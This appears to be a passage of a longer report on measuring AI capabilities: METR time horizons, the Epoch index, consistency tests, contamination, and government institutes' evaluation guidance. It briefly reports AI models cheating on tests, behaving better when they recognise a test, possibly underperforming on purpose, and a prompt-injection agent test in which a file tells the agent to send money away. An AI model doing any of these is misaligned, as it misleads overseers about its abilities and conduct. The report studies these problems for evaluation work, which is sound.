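Economists could work around the missing prices of October 2025 because they broadly agreed on what a price index should contain, but testers of AI models have much less agreement to rely on. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar exercise with different tasks, gave the same model 37.7 hours.

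*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's own interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the two results don't contradict each other. But if a law had set a trigger at 24 hours, the model would have been well below it on one figure and well above it on the other.

### The steps of an evaluation

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions and the grading. Testers decide what to measure, choose tasks, elicit the model's performance, score the results, and draw conclusions about real use. Competent people can make different choices at each step.

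Suppose testers want to measure a model's ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. One tester might ask the model expert questions. Another might run a threat simulation. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this method. Novices work through a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the tester compares their success rates to see how much the model helps. A model could know enough to score well on the expert questions and still help novices very little, because they may not know what to ask.

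The choice of tasks affects results even when the construct stays the same. In January 2026 METR revised its set of software tasks, increasing the number from 170 to 228. The measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it attributed to having no rigid rule for selecting them.

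The third step is elicitation, the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. In January, METR also replaced its own test software with a program from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Much of this could be chance, although GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software. The amount of reasoning that testers allow can have a larger effect. On one test of simple questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was fully consistent on 35 percent of question groups at low effort and 68 percent at maximum effort. Maximum effort better shows what a model can do, but it may overstate what an ordinary user gets.

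Scoring also requires decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer some questions on the same test. Its consistency score is 63 percent if refusals count as failures and 67 percent if they count as correct. Cheating is harder to handle. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that when METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. Counting successful cheats as passes raises a model's score.

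The last step, inferring how AI performs in real use, causes the most argument. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated checks of SWE-bench, a widely used AI benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those horizons from another index, so conversion errors may account for part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

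Government institutes have begun to write guidance on these choices. Researchers have also tried to put results from many tasks on a common scale, and METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon because benchmark scores meant little outside the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself can work, since models usually finish much faster than people.

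METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation resembles the Rasch model for school examinations, with human working time in place of difficulty. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task counts for less when it belongs to a group of similar tasks, so 16 variants of one task have the weight of four separate tasks. METR gets the interval by repeatedly redrawing the groups, tasks and attempts at random and fitting the curve again.

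For an invented model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

This model's 80 percent horizon is only about 1.2 hours, much shorter than the headline figure and more relevant to anyone who needs reliable work.

Failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula could account for this only by making the whole curve shallower, which raised the model's predicted success on long tasks. When METR (2026) changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed better performance.

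| Change to the method | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for errors in human times | perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

Human completion times are uncertain because few people have done the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, points out that METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and that including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's estimates for the long tasks are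 too high, the two errors would partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

How long a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship from the data instead of assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth between them probably came from crossing the range where difficulty barely increases.

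Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached the limit of METR's task set. METR put the model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval falls entirely within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the published ranges cannot show which model is stronger. Comparing the two models task by task gives a clearer answer, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

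The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. Changing the set of tasks had a larger effect, as when METR's January revision shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Similarly, the mackerel assessment showed the direction of the stock better than its size.

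### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, and uses an item response formula, a relative of the Rasch model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

In this case *p* is a model's score on a whole benchmark, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. All of these values are estimated together. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, as long as the results overlap.

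An invented example shows how this works, with *a* set to 1 for simplicity.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 27% | not tested | 1 |
| Middle | not tested | 88% | 50% | 4 |
| New | not tested | not tested | 73% | 5 |

If A's difficulty is set at 0 as the scale's starting point, the old model's 73 percent on A gives it a capability of 1. Its 27 percent on B puts B's difficulty one unit above its capability, at 2. The middle model's 88 percent on B puts its capability two units above B's difficulty, at 4. It scores 50 percent on C, so C's difficulty is also 4, and the new model's 73 percent on C gives it a capability of 5. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although the two have no benchmark in common.

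Statisticians do something similar when they replace the basket of goods in a price index. Suppose the old basket cost 20 percent more in December 2025 than in the base year, and the new basket's price rises 10 percent between then and December 2026. The chained index is then 100 × 1.20 × 1.10 = 132. The statisticians need prices for both baskets in the month that links them, just as Epoch AI needs models tested on both old and new benchmarks.

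An error in a link carries forward in both cases. If the answers to benchmark B had leaked and the middle model scored 95 percent instead of 88, its estimated capability would be 4.9. The estimates of C's difficulty and the new model's capability would also rise, to 4.9 and 5.9, even though the new model never took the leaked test. With more overlapping results, the computer could partly correct the error.

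Statistical agencies use surveys of household spending to decide how much bread should count relative to petrol in a price index. Epoch AI has no comparable survey for deciding how much mathematics should count relative to programming, so its index partly reflects which benchmarks people have chosen to build and run. Old scores can also change when new results come in, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. A law that used these scores would need to specify which version was final, as pension offices do with the price index.

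Scores on Epoch AI's index have no natural unit, so they are hard to interpret except by comparing models. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 154, with an interval of about 151.5 to 158.4. The index is more useful for tracking the pace of progress. The best score rose 90 percent faster in the two years after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, but the change came six months later and was smaller, at 40 percent.

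### Humanity's First Exam

A general score can hide failures on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for these failures with 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The set consists of 136 original questions, each with three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models and asked each question six times.

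The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

One wrong answer can greatly lower the stricter score. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a group six times and gets one question wrong once. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96 percent. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to that question, and only 5 avoid the mistake, so the group's consistency score is 33 percent.

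The table shows what each figure is useful for.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 100% | 99.3% | Whether the model can do this kind of task at all |
| Single try | 97.8% | 91.2% | How often one answer is right |
| All 16 answers correct | 92.4% | 63.0% | Whether people can rely on the answers without checking them |

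The first row matters for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once. A company that wants to automate its invoices should care more about the last row. The two models are almost equal on the first row and 29 points apart on the last, so anyone who calls one "more capable" needs to specify which measure they mean.

If errors were random, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy would give it a 70 percent chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It did much better because it got most questions right every time and a few wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

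The test is better evidence of differences between models than of a general human advantage. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Individuals answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured how consistent a person would be over 16 answers.

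It also gives another reason to doubt that how hard a question is for people predicts how hard it is for AI. Perception errors, such as miscounting objects in a picture, made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. People found the picture questions easiest and did worst on logic and arithmetic, where the models rarely failed.

### Saturated benchmarks and leaked answers

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. The item response formula shows why this happens. If *a* is 1, a model that improves from 0 to 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty raises its score from 50 to 73 percent, but improving from 3 to 4 units raises it only from 95 to 98 percent. If 2 percent of the answer key is wrong, the benchmark can hardly detect the second improvement.

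Harder tasks are a remedy for saturation, but long tasks are expensive to write, and so is measuring how long people take to complete them. In January 2026, METR doubled its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. Within about a month, its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private and compares results with and without the public ones. Removing the public tasks hardly changes the 50 percent horizon for most models, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a few AI research tasks on which the model had done far better than its predecessor.

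METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, although the drop looks like contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model was also unusually good at other tasks of the same kind, which require making a program run faster or better. METR thought the drop showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. Outsiders cannot tell for certain whether contamination affected the scores.

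Keeping test questions private helps stop models from learning them in advance, but it makes the test harder to check. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Readers can judge whether the public questions are fair, but must trust Google that the private ones are similar. Fisheries assessments carry no risk of the subjects learning from published material, so ICES can release its data and scripts after each one.

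### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. METR says that models are typically aware of this, can choose to behave better during a test, and "in fact do so". This is most damaging to tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it would deceive its users, because a model that behaves well only when tested will look safer than it is.

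Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning that it suspects it is being tested, but they will miss many cases this way. In 2026, Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of this suspicion about six times as often as the model's text mentioned it. The ratio is rough because interpreting internal activity is an uncertain science.

Capability tests face the opposite problem, because a model could fail on purpose if it had a reason to seem weak, for example if a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers who want an upper limit on what a model can do have to rule this out. In 2025, METR checked GPT-5 for this by having another AI system review its reasoning and by asking OpenAI how it had trained and tested the model. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. By early 2026, it was building better monitors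 and studying how well models could reason about tampering with a test.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as a measure that does not use tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that word is −log(0.5), or 0.69. At 25 percent the loss is 1.39. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and a related figure, perplexity, is *e* raised to the power of that average.

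*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting perplexity to "inform shared safety standards". Companies would agree on limits based partly on this measure, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Each limit would be a trigger in the same sense as the EU's deficit limit.

The measure is attractive because it does not depend on graders or human completion times, and it still shows small improvements when benchmarks have saturated. OpenAI published results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it had between 2022 and that month.

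Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. The paper compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

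| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss measures what a model learned in pretraining, while the index measures what the finished product can do, so loss alone would mislead a regulator worried about the product.

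Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its loss figure through how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z and so gives zero probability to any text containing it, which would make the model's perplexity infinite. Stronger models normally have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum. This model would stay above it however capable it became. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. A government near the EU's deficit limit has a similar reason to overstate its GDP.

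The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make models stronger. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and then advance very quickly once they relaxed the limit.

Companies cannot yet compare their loss figures directly, only the slopes of their loss curves, because each tests its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix this fairly easily by building a shared set of test data. They still support a limit on loss as part of a wider agreement.

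Kaplan proposed using several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also said it would share data with OpenAI and others. Several measures would be harder to manipulate than one, but a company could argue about which ones should count. Anthropic would also help design the measures that restrict it, and its version of the index uses internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check.

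### What METR can no longer measure

METR has struggled with the last measure on Kaplan's list. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial comparing how fast software developers worked with and without AI. In a follow-up, some developers declined to take part or withheld the jobs on which they expected AI to help most, so the results understated the benefit. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one job was no longer a good measure of how fast they worked. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

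The set of 228 tasks cannot support estimates of very high reliability either. According to METR (2026), estimating a horizon for 99 percent success would require about 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1 percent of them. People who want to leave an AI system unsupervised therefore lack the figure that would matter most to them.

On 20 November 2026 METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another,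 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to real research, but they need human graders, who may disagree in a way that automatic checks would not.

METR has also studied a company from the inside, using confidential evidence to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR concluded the pace may have doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

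## Government institutes and written standards for AI evaluation, 2023–2026

METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation for its study of the company. Since 2023, several governments have set up their own testing institutes, which could eventually give AI evaluation a public body whose methods companies accept. These institutes have tested models together and written guidance for other evaluators. Most of the guidance lists what an evaluator should consider and record, but leaves the choice of method open.

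### From two institutes to ten members

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, during the week of an international AI safety summit in England. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement. President Joe Biden had just directed the agency by executive order to create "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", according to NIST. In a public notice of 2 November, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited outside organisations to help.

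Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the American centre had changed its name again, to CAISSI. Its focus areas in March 2026 included helping American AI spread abroad and tracking competition with China, according to a staff presentation from NIST (2026). This work makes the centre an awkward judge of Chinese models, even if its tests are sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also belongs to a government with money at stake in its figures, but its job does not include promoting one side.

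In November 2024 the two institutes joined others in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Three scores for one model

Shortly before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B. The Network (2024) published their scores on two public benchmarks.

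| Tester | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The maths problems were at primary school level. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its output. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning. Correcting these differences brought Singapore's score within 0.2 points of the American one. The Network called the results aligned, although the British and American margins of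 error still didn't overlap.

The reading test includes questions that the passage does not answer. Its F1 score gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model supplied. If the model gives a four-word answer and three of those words appear in the six-word correct answer, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

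On this test, the American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, though no team had made a mistake. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four examples.

The two scores measure different things, so debugging could not close this gap. The American score is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British score to what it does when someone simply asks. Testers have to decide which they want to measure, much as statisticians had to decide whether a price index should follow a fixed list of goods or the cost of living. The scores differed this much even in unusually favourable conditions, with the institutes cooperating on a model they could all run and using tests that the Network considered probably saturated.

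### Testing across languages and testing agents

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. A second joint exercise, led by Singapore, examined whether models' safeguards also weaken outside English. Members translated about 700 English prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime into nine languages and gave them to two open models. An AI judge and human reviewers marked the answers.

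The models gave acceptable answers slightly less often in most other languages, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of their English results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the results came from a single run per language and that most languages had few reviewers. Some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The members published the results without saying which model was which, so the exercise helped other testers more than people choosing a model.

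The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The results were published in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI led a strand on hacking, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of private information, with 79 tasks on each subject. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contains an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores the instruction, and fails if it obeys it or refuses the harmless request.

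This scoring rule makes the pass rate depend on the mix of tasks. An agent that refused everything would pass every task with a malicious user and fail every task with an honest one, so it would score 50 percent if the two kinds were equally common. The pass rate also depends on how technical failures are counted. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of passes by the number of all tasks, including those that reviewers could not assess. With 70 passes, 20 failures and 10 unassessable tasks, the pass rate is 70 percent. Leaving out the unassessable tasks would raise it to 78 percent.

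The members learned from one exercise to the next. They used one AI judge in the second exercise and two in the third. They also wrote the agents' simulated tools by hand, because a tool simulated by another AI model might respond differently each time. Seah and colleagues describe the main purpose as finding out how to test agents, and give less weight to the scores.

### What the members agreed, and what they left open

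In December 2025 the members met in San Diego under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and now concentrated on the science of testing. Narrowing their purpose probably made agreement easier, as it had for the national accountants of 1944 when they decided to summarise transactions instead of measuring welfare. Members still had national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that American participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

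UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight areas of agreement that the Network published in February 2026. The Network agreed that evaluators should state their purpose before they start, and decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use. They should also consider different languages and cultures, check the quality of their results, and estimate uncertainty. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and present the main findings in language non-specialists can follow.

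The principles are sensible, but two evaluators could follow all of them and still get different scores. The members left five questions open, including the harder choices. Several members later published their own answers.

| Question left open in February 2026 | Later answer from a member |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how a model could cause harm? | The EU's AI Office wrote about which risks and opportunities an evaluation should address |
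| What should evaluators with little time or money do first? | France: identify the decision that the results will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, except dangerous content, methods of attack and some test questions |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada: flexible, because rigid rules can encourage gaming |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, beyond the underlying model? | Singapore: under realistic conditions, with standards suited to each use |

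*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the most specific guidance on statistics. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent. A second model that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79 to 92 percent, so these scores alone are weak evidence that it is better. The department wants almost every evaluation to include such an interval, and wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

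The members are far from a common trigger, as Singapore's answer shows. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) accepts that there is no universal pass mark and suggests listing failures that would be unacceptable in a particular product, or comparing the product with an earlier version or with human performance. This is practical advice for a company launching a chatbot, but a government that wanted one limit for every company would still have to choose the number itself.

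### The best practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It covers existing automated tests, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers.

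An evaluator starts with the objective, such as comparing several models or assessing whether one could help hackers. The evaluator then defines the construct precisely, for example as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. If the construct has several parts, the evaluator should measure each separately. The evaluator should also explain why the tasks represent the construct, compare the test with others on the same subject, and acknowledge its limitations.

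The evaluator then surveys public AI benchmarks. The Network advises reading some of the questions, checking whether leading models already score near the maximum, and considering whether the answers may have leaked into training data. A benchmark also needs enough varied questions to support a general conclusion. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour skills that are easy to mark by machine. It therefore wants people to check a representative sample of the automated marks.

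The guidance next covers the protocol, the full set of procedures for running the test. All models should be marked by the same rules, but an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do may adapt the wording of the instructions to suit it. Under this advice, the British and American reading scores from 2024 would probably both be acceptable despite the 9.4-point gap between them, provided each team explained its purpose and recorded its prompts, which would help explain the gap.

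The most exact instructions concern elicitation. Adjusting prompts on the same questions used for the reported score can inflate that score. The Network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for a first look, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the test, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score.

This protection makes the final score less precise. An evaluator with a 200-question benchmark might use 5 questions for the first look and 145 for adjustment, leaving 50 for the final score. If the model answers 40 of those 50 correctly, the 95 percent interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. The same success rate on all 200 questions would give an interval of about 74 to 85 percent. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could keep a larger share for scoring.

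Evaluators should record every setting that might affect the result, including the model's version, the amount of reasoning allowed, the company hosting it, and whether its safeguards were on. The hosting company matters because some run compressed versions of a model or limit how much text it can read at once.

The last step is debugging. Evaluators should start with small runs, read transcripts, and look for models that cheat, refuse to answer or recognise the test. They should compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This check might have revealed Singapore's problem with the maths test sooner. It could also introduce bias, because evaluators who look hard for errors only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Checking some unsurprising results just as closely would reduce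 that risk.

### What the document leaves out

The document does not explain how to build a new test or how to interpret the results. It also excludes:

- tests of agents
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave
- assessments that need expert judgement
- uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps a person do a task
- open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test

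Many of the tests that matter most for public safety are on this list, including tests of agents, such as exercises in which a model tries to break into a practice network. The Network says much of its advice also applies to agents, and it refers readers to other publications for the rest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next guidance.

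The lack of guidance on interpreting scores is a larger problem for anyone who wants to attach consequences to them. An evaluator could follow every step and report that a model answered 80 percent of chemistry questions correctly, but still not know whether that result means the model is dangerous.

### NIST's guidance and its hidden tests

The Network based its document on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. The American draft has a similar structure but also has a third part on analysing and reporting results. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and account for chance variation, both between a model's attempts at the same question and in which questions the test contains. The guidance is voluntary, and the Network still cited it as a draft in July.

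CAISI took comments for 60 days but did not plan to publish them, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The national accountants, by contrast, published a report on the responses to their 2024 consultation. Outsiders therefore have less chance to see which objections CAISI received and how it dealt with them.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 models, argued that the draft concentrated too much on average accuracy. Two hypothetical agents might each complete 70 percent of their tasks. If one always fails at the same kind of task, a company can give that work to people, but if the other fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything it does. The draft presents repeated attempts mainly as a way to gain more certainty at a higher cost, whereas the researchers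 wanted them to be a basic requirement and used five attempts per task themselves. They also wanted reports to separate trivial errors from serious ones, such as deleting a company's database.

These proposals would make reports more useful but testing more expensive. The Network's members had already failed to agree on what evaluators with limited resources should do first.

Uplift studies, which the Network left out, are the subject of a newer draft. CAISSI released it on 24 November 2026 as SP 2400-801 and will accept comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now lists among its topics.) Researchers typically assign participants at random and then compare success rates, as in the Frontier Model Forum's threat simulations:

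uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose 40 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with AI and 25 of 100 complete it without. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28. With 200 participants, researchers therefore could not tell a trivial effect from a very large one. They also need people who are willing to work without AI, which was a problem in METR's trials of software developers.

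Another part of NIST both writes about tests and runs them. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside organisations supply a task and private data, and developers submit models. NIST keeps the data hidden so that leaked answers can't inflate the results, scores every model the same way, and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. It hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026).

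At its launch, the programme had three tests and results from one model. The tests covered quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could help with an attack. Taking part is voluntary. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's performance on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

CAISSI has also worked with Scale AI on a test closer to public safety. In October 2026 the company released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the partnership. Public work like this has become more valuable since US government testing of leading models became classified in 2026.

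### Which texts bind anyone

The institutes' guidance has no legal force, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the law another way.

The Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test as the evaluator ran it. Singapore's first maths score lacked this because its software had graded answers incorrectly. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

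These demands rule out careless testing but do not require a particular method. The British and American reading scores could both be reproducible if the teams shared their prompts, and each could be valid for a different kind of user. When the EU made the System of National Accounts binding, it gave statistical offices detailed definitions for calculating one total, whereas the Code sets quality standards and lets developers justify their own tests.

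| Text or programme | Legal force | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's best practice document | None | Separate questions for adjustment and scoring, and what to record | Construct, benchmark, effort and meaning of the score |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | None | Steps for designing, running and reporting a test | Construct, benchmark and effort |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Rules apply only to volunteers | Data, task and scoring | What the scores mean elsewhere |
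| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Three qualities that evaluations must have | Choice of test and its size |

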